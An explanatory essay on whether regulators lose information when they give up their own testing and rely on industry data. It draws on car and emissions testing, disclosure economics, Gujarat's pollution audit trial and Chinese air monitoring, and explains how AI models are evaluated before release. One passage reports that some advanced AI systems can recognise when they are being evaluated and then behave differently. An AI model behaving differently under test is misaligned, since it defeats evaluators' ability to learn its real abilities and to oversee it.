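# Government testing capacity and reliance on industry data in AI safety

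## What independent testing capacity is, and who tests what

Independent testing capacity is the staff, equipment, access, money and authority that a body needs to test a product and report the result without the maker's consent. A government that lacks it must rely on industry-supplied data, meaning test results or records that the firm being assessed produced, paid for or selected. Most regulators use both their own tests and industry data. Some have closed or cut back their own testing, and governments had almost no capacity to test artificial intelligence (AI) before 2023. The central question is whether a regulator that loses its own tests becomes less well informed, and whether that causes harm.

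### Three ways to learn whether a car is safe

A regulator can test a product itself, rely on a third party to test it, or review data the maker provides. Car regulators use all three methods, often for the same car.

In government testing in the strict sense, a public body's own staff do the tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates vehicle exhaust, does this in its own laboratory. A driver takes the car through a fixed schedule of speeds and temperatures on a dynamometer, a kind of treadmill for cars, while a hose on the tailpipe collects the exhaust. Instruments measure the carbon in the exhaust to determine how much fuel the car burned. According to EPA's *Vehicle Certification and Compliance Testing*, the laboratory also tests used cars, usually between one and seven years old, to see whether their emission controls still work.

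In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) pays private laboratories to test the crash safety of new cars. It buys the cars from ordinary dealerships so that it gets the same car a customer would. The laboratories follow the agency's step-by-step instructions and fill in its check sheets. If a car seems to fail, an investigation follows, which can end in a recall. NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, a 2013 account of the office in charge, says that the manufacturer may examine the failed car, review the calibration of the instruments and question the laboratory's staff.

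Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), as adopted, national approval authorities designate third parties called "technical services", which either run the required tests in their own facilities or supervise tests at the manufacturer's site. Britain has a similar system, and the Vehicle Certification Agency's (VCA) *Technical Services* lists commercial test houses such as TÜV SÜD and UTAC alongside the agency itself. The EU rules even allow a manufacturer's in-house laboratory to act as a technical service, provided it has accreditation, which is formal recognition of its competence by a body with the authority to give it. At that point third-party testing becomes delegation, in which a regulator lets a firm or private body carry out checks in its name.

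Regulators also rely on the manufacturer's own data. Each carmaker certifies that its vehicles meet the federal standards, and NHTSA does not approve them. When a small firm in California asked in 1996 which tests it had to run, NHTSA replied that the law required none. The firm could certify on the basis of computer simulations, engineering studies or calculations, though the agency called physical testing the soundest way and advised it to keep the data in case anyone asked. The agency has largely kept this position, and NHTSA (2020) repeated that the test procedures in the standards apply to its own compliance checks. Fuel economy testing works similarly. Manufacturers supply the figures on the window sticker, and the government confirms about 15% of the test results, according to EPA's *Fuel Economy and EV Range Testing*. A back-check is a repeat measurement of this kind, which someone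 else makes to see whether the first tester reported truthfully.

A carmaker knows its cars better than anyone else and can supply data on every model on sale, but it also decides which test runs to report. An outside laboratory can spread the cost of expensive equipment over many clients, though the regulator then has to distinguish competent laboratories from those that go easy on their clients. A regulator that runs its own tests gets results that nobody else influenced, but only for the few products it can afford to test. If it closes its laboratory, it can still use the other two arrangements, so the closure does not necessarily do damage.

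AI has all three as well. Developers, the companies that build and release AI models, test their own products (first-party testing). The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) reports that the European Commission has hired outside specialists, including METR, to help its regulators. METR is a non-profit in Berkeley that measures dangerous abilities in AI models. A few governments now employ their own testers.

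### What a tester needs

Laboratories are the visible part of testing capacity and may be the easiest part for a regulator to hire. Contractors do all of the testing in NHTSA's compliance programme, which has run since 1968. The agency itself chooses the cars, controls the written procedure and the budget, employs the engineers who analyse the data, and can open an investigation.

Testing capacity consists of skilled staff, a laboratory (for AI, mostly computing power), access to the product, methods, money, and authority to publish. These parts depend on one another. Without money to buy cars from dealers, NHTSA would have to ask the manufacturers for them, and the manufacturers would choose which cars it tested. Without a written procedure, two laboratories could crash the same model and get results that can't be compared. Engineers who have no laboratory, either their own or a hired one,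 can only read the manufacturer's reports.

The weak point in AI testing is access, because testers can buy a car but must get an unreleased model from its developer. Without that access, evaluators have to work on the commercial version, when the public is already exposed to any danger they find. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that this version's guardrails can hide what the model is able to do, and that limits on the number of queries can keep the sample too small for a reliable result.

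Evaluators also need access for long enough. With three weeks or less, they usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations. Anthropic gave the British government's testers and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, less than a week with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Skilled staff and plenty of computing power only partly make up for a shortage of time.

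Skill matters because a model's behavior in a test depends heavily on how the tester prompts it and which tools the tester gives it, so an unskilled tester with full access can report a dangerous model as harmless. Even a good test does the public little good if the result stays private. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers who give outside assessors access to non-public information can substantially influence the timing and scope of the assessment and whether anyone publishes it.

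The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, advertises much the same resources: £66 million of funding a year, priority use of public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, and access to leading models before release. The government can guarantee the funding and computing itself, but access to the models comes from the developers.

Testing does not always stop completely when one part is missing. Skilled testers can still learn a good deal about a model after its release, and a contractor can substitute for a missing laboratory. But a missing part greatly weakens the others, so counting only staff or money will overstate what a testing body can do.

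### What an AI evaluation is

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defines an AI evaluation, roughly, as an assessment of a model's safety-relevant properties. Testers check whether the model makes an attack easier for someone who wants to cause harm, whether its safeguards hold, and whether it can deceive the people who operate it. When they do this before public release, it is called a pre-deployment evaluation.

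Testers pick an ability that worries them, write tasks that require it, run the model on those tasks many times, and score the answers. They also vary the prompts and tools to draw out the model's best performance, which the field calls elicitation. Some tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, while others need people. In a summary of the British institute's early methods, the trade association techUK (2024) lists attempts to break a model's safeguards; "human uplift" tests, which assess how much a model would help a bad actor do harm in the real world; and agent tests, in which the model works semi-autonomously with external tools.

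An AI evaluation can establish less than a crash test can. Federal standards set a minimum that cars must meet, so a crash test gives a pass or a fail. AI testers have few agreed pass marks, and the British institute said from the outset that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe".

Car testers also know roughly how to estimate performance on the road from laboratory results. An electric car that covers 200 miles on EPA's highway test is credited with 140, because the agency's most common method multiplies the result by 0.7 to allow for fast driving, heating and air conditioning. AI testers have no agreed conversion factor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by about 100 experts, concludes that benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict behaviour in real use. It cites a medical study in which models with strong scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous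 responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that even in the laboratory, the same model's measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on the test's format.

Unlike a car in a crash test, some advanced AI systems can recognise when they are being evaluated and then behave differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this among the problems that researchers need to solve.

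AI evaluations are therefore better evidence that a model can do something dangerous than that it can't. If a competent team gets a model to carry out a dangerous task, that is fairly solid evidence of the ability. A failed attempt may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the team prompted it badly, ran out of time, or tested a model that had detected the test. This is one reason it matters how good the testers are and what the developer lets them see.

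Testers may have black-box, grey-box or white-box access to a model. With black-box access, they send the model questions and read its replies, sometimes along with its written reasoning. With grey-box access, they can use some of the model's internals. They may see the probability it assigns to each possible next word fragment, observe some of its internal activity, or train it further on chosen data. With white-box access, they have full access to the internals and can alter the model's internal states.

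Testers can measure rare behavior more easily if they can see inside the model. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous reply to a prompt once in 10,000 tries. A black-box tester who sends the prompt 1,000 times has slightly less than a 10% chance of seeing that reply, and needs about 30,000 tries to raise the chance to 95%. A tester who can see the model's probabilities can calculate the reply's probability directly. The same information can also help a thief reconstruct the model, but Charnock and colleagues think developers can contain most of this risk, for instance by keeping the model on their own servers during testing.

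Testers may also ask for a version of the model with the safeguards removed. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and often add classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous questions or answers. A refusal shows that the safeguard worked that time, but it reveals little about what the model could do for someone who got past it. So some developers give testers a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse, or switch off the filters for them. Testers using these versions still work from outside.

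### Why governments began to test AI in 2023

In his October 2023 speech, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, gave reasons for governments to test AI themselves. He said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it. They were competing to build the best models quickest, he said, and the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He added that only governments can properly assess risks to national security, and that a state cannot write sensible laws about something it does not yet understand.

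"Only" was a slight exaggeration. A government paper the following month counted a small number of private organisations that evaluated the most advanced systems. But it agreed that most evaluations took place inside the leading companies, and that neither governments nor anyone else outside could verify the results. Britain therefore set up an AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* listed its first task as setting up processes and systems to test new models before launch. The institute was not to be a regulator, and it took no responsibility for release decisions. The United States announced its own institute at about the same time, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. That institute later became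 CAISI and, in autumn 2026, CAISSI.

### Closed, starved and never built

A regulator can lack its own tests for different reasons. The government may have sold or closed a working laboratory, as Ontario closed the public laboratories that tested its towns' drinking water. It may have kept the office and its legal duty but let the staff, equipment or budget run down, or it may never have built a laboratory at all.

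The difference affects what investigators can learn from a case. A closure has a date, so an investigator can compare what the regulator knew before and after it. Starvation is harder to study because the organisation chart stays the same for years and no single decision marks when the tests stopped being any good. Where capacity never existed, there is no earlier period to compare with, so the only comparisons are with other countries or industries.

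The remedies also differ. After a closure, some people still remember how to run the tests, and a successor can reuse the old procedures. A government that starts from nothing has to find the people and, in AI, work out many of the methods too. After almost eight months of operation, including its time as a taskforce, the British AI Safety Institute had 23 technical researchers and had only begun to test models before release. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that AI systems still got less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Several of them work for organisations that sell or carry out such scrutiny, so they have an interest in the finding, though the small number of researchers in Britain gives it some support.

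Governments have mostly never built the capacity to test AI, whereas the best-documented harms in other industries followed the loss of existing testing capacity. Lessons from one situation therefore don't automatically apply to the other. This difference may narrow, since a government could now cut the funding of an institute founded in 2023 or close it.

The central question also has two parts, which can have different answers: whether a regulator knows less after it gives up its tests, and whether people are harmed as a result. A regulator may know less without anyone being harmed, because the makers are careful or the products were safe anyway. It may also know plenty but lack the power to act. A regulator may even lose nothing by closing a poor laboratory, if the makers have better equipment and report honestly. How much their honesty matters depends on what a firm stands to gain by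 choosing which results to show.

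## Why a firm's own data can mislead a regulator, and how testing skill is lost

Economists have argued that a firm gains nothing by choosing which test results to show. A regulator that knows the firm is withholding some of its data can assume the missing results are bad, so a firm with decent results will disclose them to avoid suspicion. If they are right, a sufficiently suspicious regulator could close its own laboratory and still learn everything from the firm's data.

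### Reading silence as bad news

Suppose five carmakers each know their own car's safety score, from 1 for the worst car to 5 for the best, and the regulator can verify any score it sees. If nobody reports, the regulator assumes the average, 3, for every car. The makers of the 4 and the 5 do better by reporting. The unreported cars now average 2, so the maker of the 3 reports as well. That leaves the 1 and the 2, which average 1.5, so the maker of the 2 also reports. Only the maker of the worst car stays silent, and the regulator can infer that its car scored 1. Economists call this unraveling.

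Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version and credited essentially the same argument to a 1980 paper by Sanford Grossman. His main example is a salesman on commission who holds several facts about a product, though he also mentions a regulated firm facing a regulator. The salesman may report a fact, conceal it or describe it vaguely, but he can't lie. Milgrom showed that the salesman discloses everything that matters to the buyer's decision. A salesman can always produce his facts, so he never has to accept a judgment worse than they deserve. Because a rational buyer's judgments are right on average and none is too harsh, none can be too generous either, so the salesman gains nothing by concealing facts.

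How far this applies to safety regulation depends on the assumptions. Milgrom justified one of them, the ban on lying, by pointing to product demonstrations and truth-in-advertising laws. A regulator without a laboratory can't demand much of a demonstration, so it has to rely on the law, which deters false reports only if someone can detect them.

Milgrom's buyer can also verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Milgrom called this an extreme form of the assumption. He suggested studying a salesman who holds an unknown number of facts, and later economists did. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), their results commonly show that unraveling fails when nobody knows how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove that there is no more.

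Some firms that disclose no test results have none. According to *Certification Design with Common Values*, the economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that sellers of poor goods can then hide among sellers who never learned the quality of theirs. US car regulation allows this because the law requires no particular tests, so a maker with no crash results may not have crashed any cars. A maker that expects bad results also has a reason not to test.

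A regulator that can only approve or refuse a product may not see a firm's data, even if it knows exactly what data the firm has. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) finds that firms may not disclose everything when the decision-maker has only a few options. Suppose a regulator approves products with an expected score of at least 5 out of 10, and two firms have products that score 4 and 8. If neither firm reports its score, the regulator may reasonably expect a 6 from each and approve both. The firm whose product scores 8 has nothing to gain from proving it, so the product that scores 4 is approved too.

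The cost of disclosure is a weaker reason for a firm to withhold test results. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that unraveling can still occur despite such costs, unless they are so large that some firms would do worse by reporting than if everyone assumed the worst about them. Handing over the result of a completed test usually costs a firm little, although trade secrets can make disclosure expensive.

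Regulators also have to be suspicious of what firms leave out, and people often aren't suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which a sender with private information could disclose it to a receiver or stay silent. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were too trusting about the withheld information, at least when they did not get repeated feedback on their guesses. Senders predicted receivers' behavior accurately on average, so they had good reason to stay silent. A professional safety regulator may do better than these players, but it may also wait years before an accident reveals a wrong guess.

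*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviewed evidence from real markets, mainly healthcare, education and finance, and concluded that unraveling often does not occur. I think the most damaging of these problems for a regulator is that a firm can hide how many tests it ran, because this lets it mislead without reporting a single false result.

### One pass out of ten

Suppose 300 of 1,000 products are unsafe, and an unsafe product passes a test with probability 0.2 while a safe one passes with probability 0.95. If each product is tested once, 60 unsafe products and 665 safe ones pass. About 8% of the products that pass are unsafe, compared with 30% of all the products.

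Each firm could instead run the test ten times in private and report a single pass if it gets one. An unsafe product would fail all ten runs with probability 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 11%, so 268 of the 300 unsafe products would get a pass, as would practically all of the safe ones. About 28% of the products with a pass would then be unsafe, so the regulator would learn almost nothing from a reported pass.

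| Private runs per product | Chance that an unsafe product passes at least once | Unsafe share of products with a reported pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 8% |
| 3 | 49% | 17% |
| 5 | 67% | 22% |
| 10 | 89% | 28% |

Every reported result in this example is true. The full record would almost always show whether the product is safe, since an unsafe product passes two runs in ten on average and a safe one passes nine or ten. A suspicious regulator could assume that every firm ran ten tests, but it would then misjudge an honest firm that ran only one and cannot prove it.

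The example assumes that runs are independent, but real repeats often aren't. If a weak door frame fails in one crash, it will probably fail in the next, so extra runs help the firm less. If a product always gives the same result, the firm gains nothing from repetition, and the unsafe share stays at 8%. A firm can regain some independence by varying the laboratory, the test conditions or the product itself.

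Something similar has happened with AI models. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a handful of developers could privately test several variants on it before release and retract scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models. Choosing the best score biased the rankings, though some of the advantage may have been real, since the variants were different models and one may have been better than the rest. The leaderboard does not measure safety, but developers also choose which of their safety results to publish.

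A firm that can hide bad results also has reason to take more risks with its designs, because it can report the risky designs that succeed and withhold the results of those that fail.

A regulator that watches every test can also end up worse off. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) models a firm that tests a product in stages and a decision-maker who can withdraw it. Both would make the same choice if they knew the truth about the product, but the decision-maker has the higher safety standard. Under some conditions, both do better when the firm tests in private. An earlier version (Herresthal, 2020) explains that a firm under observation may stop testing early, even when another test could benefit both. This is a reason not to treat every private trial as suspect, but it applies to firms whose interests are fairly close to the regulator's, and the regulator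 may not know which firms those are.

### How much checking keeps a firm honest

A regulator can keep firms honest without repeating every test if it checks often enough that firms expect to lose more than they gain by lying.

Let g be what a firm gains from an undetected false claim, f what it loses if the claim is detected, and p the probability of detection. An honest firm gets zero. A firm that lies gains g with probability 1 − p and loses f with probability p, so its expected gain is (1 − p)g − pf. Lying is no better than honesty when this is zero or less, which is when p is at least g/(g + f).

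With g = 1 and f = 9, the threshold is 10%. These numbers and those in the rest of this section are illustrative. The detection probability, p, is the share of products the regulator tests multiplied by the chance that a test finds the fault. If a regulator tests 20% of products and finds 90% of the faults in those it tests, p is 18%, which is above the threshold. A firm that lies then expects to lose 0.8.

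After a budget cut, the regulator tests 12% of products, and its remaining staff find only half of the faults. This lowers p to 6%, and a firm that lies expects to gain 0.4. The regulator still has a laboratory and catches some firms, but it no longer deters this one. Either cut alone would have left deterrence barely intact, because p would have been 10.8% with fewer tests or exactly 10% with worse ones. A finance ministry could therefore make one cut, see no harm, and conclude that it was safe to make the other in a later year.

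Real firms differ in what they stand to gain and lose, so honesty across an industry would decline gradually. Some firms would be honest without any checks. Accidents, employees and competitors also expose false claims, so detection doesn't depend only on the regulator's tests.

Higher fines can make up for fewer tests, up to a point. At a detection rate of 6%, a firm must lose almost 16 times as much if caught as it gains if not caught before honesty is more profitable, and a firm can't pay more than it owns. Fines also don't correct honest mistakes, because a firm that believes its faulty product is sound sees no reason to fix it. Somebody has to find the fault, and the cut in testing reduces the regulator's chance of doing so from 18% to 6%.

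EPA checks about 15% of results in its fuel economy programme. If carmakers faced the gains and losses in this example, those checks would have to expose at least two-thirds of the false figures they covered to deter false reporting. The same reasoning applies to a regulator that relies on hired testers and back-checks their work, as researchers did in a trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

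### How testing skill drains away

A regulator's annual report shows cuts to the number of tests, but it usually doesn't show when each test becomes less likely to find a fault.

A testing team's skill can be treated as a stock that shrinks as people leave. If 20% of it is lost each year and nobody replaces the people who leave, 80% is left after one year, 64% after two, 51% after three and about 11% after ten.

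This loss of skill is enough to end deterrence even if the number of tests stays the same. The regulator that tests 20% of products and finds 90% of faults starts with a detection probability of 18%. If its ability to find faults falls in step with its skill, that probability drops to 14.4% after one year, 11.5% after two and 9.2% after three, falling below the 10% threshold during the third year.

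Hiring slows the decline. A team of 50 that loses 20% a year needs ten recruits a year to stay the same size, and with only five it shrinks towards 25. But even a team that stays the same size loses skill if the people leaving have ten years' experience and their replacements have none. Written procedures preserve part of what the old staff knew, but they are less help with judgment, such as telling whether an odd reading comes from a faulty instrument or a faulty product.

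A minister can close a laboratory in a day, but rebuilding it takes longer, partly because it needs a building, equipment and accreditation, and partly because experienced testers have to train the new ones. Suppose five people remain from the team of 50. Each can train one newcomer over two years, experienced staff still leave at 20% a year, and no trainee drops out. After two years, about three of the five remain, and with the five trainees the team has eight people. At that rate, it needs eight to ten years to get back to 50. Hiring trained people from elsewhere could speed this up, but for a specialised product, most of them may work for the firms the regulator is supposed to check.

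If a regulator has no skilled testers left, it can't start training new ones on its own. It has to borrow its first teachers from universities, foreign regulators or industry.

Testing skill is also lost when products change quickly, because tests go out of date. If 30% of a team's methods become useless each year and nobody writes new ones, the team loses half its useful skill in about two years, even if no one leaves. If 20% of the staff also leave each year, this takes about 14 months. An AI testing team therefore has to spend part of its time writing new tests just to remain as good as it was. A budget that stays the same for years can also have the effect of a cut if the number of products grows. If a regulator keeps testing the same number of products while the market doubles, the share it tests might fall from 20% to 10%. Even if it has a 90% chance of finding each fault in the products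 it tests, its chance of detecting a given fault in the market is then only 9%.

### Depending on firms to understand the product

A regulator that has lost its testers may still have lawyers, economists and a legal duty to write rules. It then depends on firms for both test results and an explanation of what they mean.

McCarty (2014), in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture*, connects this dependence with regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. He starts from the debate on financial reform after the 2007 crisis, when some reformers wanted to break up large banks and limit the products they could sell. He argues that the more complex an industry is, the harder it is for a regulator to work out the effects of a rule for itself. A regulator with little capacity of its own has to get its information and expertise from the industry, and policy moves towards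 what the industry wants, even without bribery.

The regulator's dependence can be rational. Without its own testers, it must either accept a firm's biased advice or write a rule with limited knowledge of the product. If the product is simple, that rule may be only slightly wrong, so the regulator can refuse heavily slanted advice. If the product is complex, the rule could be disastrous, so the regulator will tolerate much more bias to avoid it. With its own testers, the regulator can check the advice instead.

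One response is to make the subject simpler. Mark Calabria, writing in ProMarket, puts simplicity first among the ways to limit capture, because special interests have the most influence when regulators need the industry's help to understand an issue. Breaking up a bank might make it easier to supervise. A regulator can't do much to simplify an AI model, although it can keep its rules simple. McCarty and other contributors to Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) suggest another response, which is to cultivate diverse and independent experts.

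Firms can also mislead a regulator by telling it too much. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how this happens when US agencies write rules. An agency must consider every comment it receives, and a firm can sue if the agency overlooks something important. Comments can be any length, and officials have to spend the time reading them, so firms have reason to send everything. Groups with less money can't keep up and drop out, which leaves the agency hearing only from the industry. Wagner calls this information capture. It can happen even when officials are determined to resist it, and even when firms aren't trying to manipulate anyone.

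Wagner's main evidence comes from a preliminary study of EPA rules on toxic air pollution. Before EPA published a proposed rule, it recorded an average of 153 contacts with industry, nine with state and local regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. That is about 220 industry contacts for each public interest contact, although Wagner's main text puts the ratio at more than 700. Industry later sent more than 76% of the formal comments, and public interest representatives, here including state and local regulators, sent about 5%. A separate study of hazardous waste rules by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese found that businesses took part in 96% of them and national environmental groups in 44%.

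These figures show who talked to the agency, but not whether they influenced its decisions. Wagner argues that volume does bring influence, because each detailed objection is a possible lawsuit and the agency has reason to settle it in advance. Steven Croley, another legal scholar, disagrees because he thinks that agencies take bias into account when they use information and that rival groups will rebut it. His argument is persuasive for well-known rules where rival groups are active, but weaker for the air pollution rules, where those groups were mostly absent and major newspapers covered fewer than 15% of the rules.

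Wagner writes about rulemaking, but a safety file can have the same problem. Milgrom found that when a buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, the salesman shows him the most favorable ones. A clever buyer can allow for this by assuming that every other fact is no better than the worst one he saw. An agency that receives 10,000 pages has formally seen everything, including the bad results on page 7,000, so it can't make the same assumption. It needs people who know which page to look for, often people who have run such tests themselves.

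### What firms know better, and what a second test buys

Regulators still have good reason to rely on firms. Firms built the product, have usually tested it far more than any regulator could, and know where it is likely to break. One EPA official told Coglianese that the agency brought companies in early because officials working from textbooks would write rules that were "ridiculous because we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating." A regulator that refused industry data on principle would know less and probably make worse decisions. In the calculations above, a complete record of ten company tests gives a regulator much more information than a single test of its own.

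The objection about money is that a government test of a product that has already passed is mostly a repeat. In the invented example, 725 of the 1,000 products pass one honest company test. Testing all 725 again would catch 48 of the 60 unsafe products that got through, or about one for every 15 tests. It would also wrongly fail 33 safe products. Retesting may be worth the money when the fault could make a car deadly, but not when it only makes a radio stop working.

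The regulator can also avoid most of the expense by testing only a sample, since the threat of a check is enough to deter many firms. The objection to duplicate testing is therefore weaker when a regulator repeats one test in five than when it repeats them all. Duplicate testing also catches more unsafe products per test when firms are less honest. If each firm runs its test ten times and reports only one pass, a single government test of every product with a pass catches 214 unsafe products, or one for every four or five tests. The unsafe share falls from 28% to about 7%, slightly below what a single honest company test would have achieved.

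## Experiments on who chooses, pays and checks the tester

A regulator can require firms to use outside testers and still get little honest information if the firms choose and pay them. A laboratory may lose clients by reporting bad results and attract them with a reputation for leniency. To show that this happens in practice, researchers need a second, trustworthy measurement of the same thing. Economists had one in a randomised trial among polluting factories in India, while studies of Chinese air monitors and American bond ratings had partial substitutes.

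### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hires and pays a private audit firm. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in wastewater and boiler smoke, and send their report to the plant and the state's Pollution Control Board.

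The safeguards were strict on paper, but hardly anyone checked the auditors' readings. Audit teams needed qualified staff and fresh certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements. The board thought the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a formal review.

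With the board's cooperation, the economists randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, to the new rules. The other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. The trial covered the audits of 2009 and 2010.

Each plant under the new rules had to accept an auditor whom the researchers picked at random. The auditor received 45,000 rupees from a central pool, regardless of what it reported. Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check, but the visits were unannounced. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate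 quarter got 35,000, which left the average unchanged.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at a sample of plants under the ordinary system. These results never went to the board or affected anyone's pay, but they let the researchers compare auditors' figures with the colleges' figures in both groups.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, and they placed 73% of plants just under it, at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks found 59% of plants over the limit and only 19% in that band. If plants had simply been aiming just under the limit to save money, the back-check readings would have bunched there too.

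The pattern held across the eight air and water pollutants in the main comparison. The percentages in this table are calculated from the regression results of Duflo and colleagues.

| Share of readings | Ordinary system: auditors | Ordinary system: back-checks | New rules: auditors | New rules: back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Just within it (75–100% of the limit) | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |

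False reports of compliance therefore fell from about 29% of readings to about 5%. Auditors hid about two in three violations under the ordinary system and about one in seven under the new rules.

Of the 34 audit firms active in the second year, 15 worked under both systems at once, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. Reports under the new rules were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. Comparing reports from the same firm avoids overstating the rules' effect if better auditors had volunteered for the better-paid work. Because a firm with the same certification and equipment reported differently depending on who had hired it, counting Gujarat's qualified testers would not have revealed the problem.

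### Whether the plants became cleaner

More honest reports don't necessarily mean less pollution, so about six months after the last audits, the researchers had teams measure pollution at plants in both groups, including plants that had never filed an audit. They left out plants that were getting extra inspections in a parallel experiment.

Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average.) Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could also be chance.

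The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because plants only slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. When the board's own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the board issued a closure notice or cut off its power more than 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

This result is less certain than the one about false reports. A few plants in the comparison group had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimated reduction roughly in half, to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings are genuine, since those plants had a history of violations. They estimate the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive.

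Plants under the new rules reported more pollution than the others, even though they were emitting less. An official who saw only the audits would have concluded that the reform was failing. A regulator that improves its testing should expect its figures to get worse at first.

### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't separate the effects of the package's parts, because each plant under the new rules got all of them. The sample of 473 plants was too small to test each part on its own.

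The parts probably depended on one another. If auditors had been free to compete for clients, a reputation for leniency would still have won them business, even with some back-checks. Without back-checks, an auditor could have pocketed the higher fee or shared it with the plant. At the old price, randomly assigned auditors could not have afforded the measurements.

Weaker evidence suggests that money and checking each mattered. Reported pollution under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, but did not jump in the other group. Since every auditor under the new rules became eligible for the bonus at once, something else that changed then could have caused the jump. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the ordinary system after a recent surprise back-check there.

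Reporting was more honest even in the first year, when the researchers had announced no penalty for a bad back-check. Auditors may have expected one anyway, such as losing their certification or their place in the scheme, and that expectation may have been enough to change what they reported.

A government that copied only the random assignment and let firms bargain over the fee would have little reason to expect Gujarat's results. Even the whole package might not produce them for longer than the trial's two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers could eventually start colluding with auditors.

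### Chinese cities that measured their own air

Public testers can have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's private auditors. Until about 2013, Chinese cities collected their own air pollution readings and passed them to the central government, which had made cleaner air one of the targets that affected local officials' promotions. Nobody validated the data, so a city could leave out its worst hours or report a lower number.

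The central government then connected the stations to a national network, which sent readings to Beijing and the public in real time. If nearby stations gave inconsistent figures, the system raised an alert. The cities kept the same instruments and method for measuring PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across. They joined the network on different dates, many on deadlines of 1 January 2013 or 2014.

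Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, looked for false reporting around the dates when cities changed their reporting systems. Real air quality changes with the weather and the season, but it should not jump on the day of the switch, as reported PM10 did. Their 2020 working paper of the same title, which covers 654 stations in 123 cities, puts the rise at 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average level after the switch.

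The jump came from a change in measurement, not in the air. Satellite readings of haze and monitors at US consulates in five Chinese cities showed no jump at the switch. Temperature, rainfall, humidity and wind showed none either.

A city could have chosen to switch in a cleaner season to hide its past figures, but the jump was larger, at 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that switched at their deadline. The new system also required at least 20 hours of data for a daily average, up from 12, but Greenstone and colleagues found that this change alone could not have produced the jump. For the following year, reported levels stayed about a quarter to a third higher than in cities that had not yet switched.

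Of the 74 cities with enough data for separate estimates, 33 showed a clear jump, and in 12 it exceeded 75 micrograms. Poorer cities and those with dirtier air were more likely to have under-reported. PM10 almost always determined a city's score on the official pollution index, and it was also the pollutant with the large jump. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change. Careless measurement would probably have affected all three, so the under-reporting looks deliberate.

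The false figures probably harmed residents. Monthly online searches for anti-haze masks roughly tripled after the switch, and searches for air filters rose by 17% to 20%. Publicity about pollution increased at the same time, so these increases can't be attributed entirely to the corrected figures.

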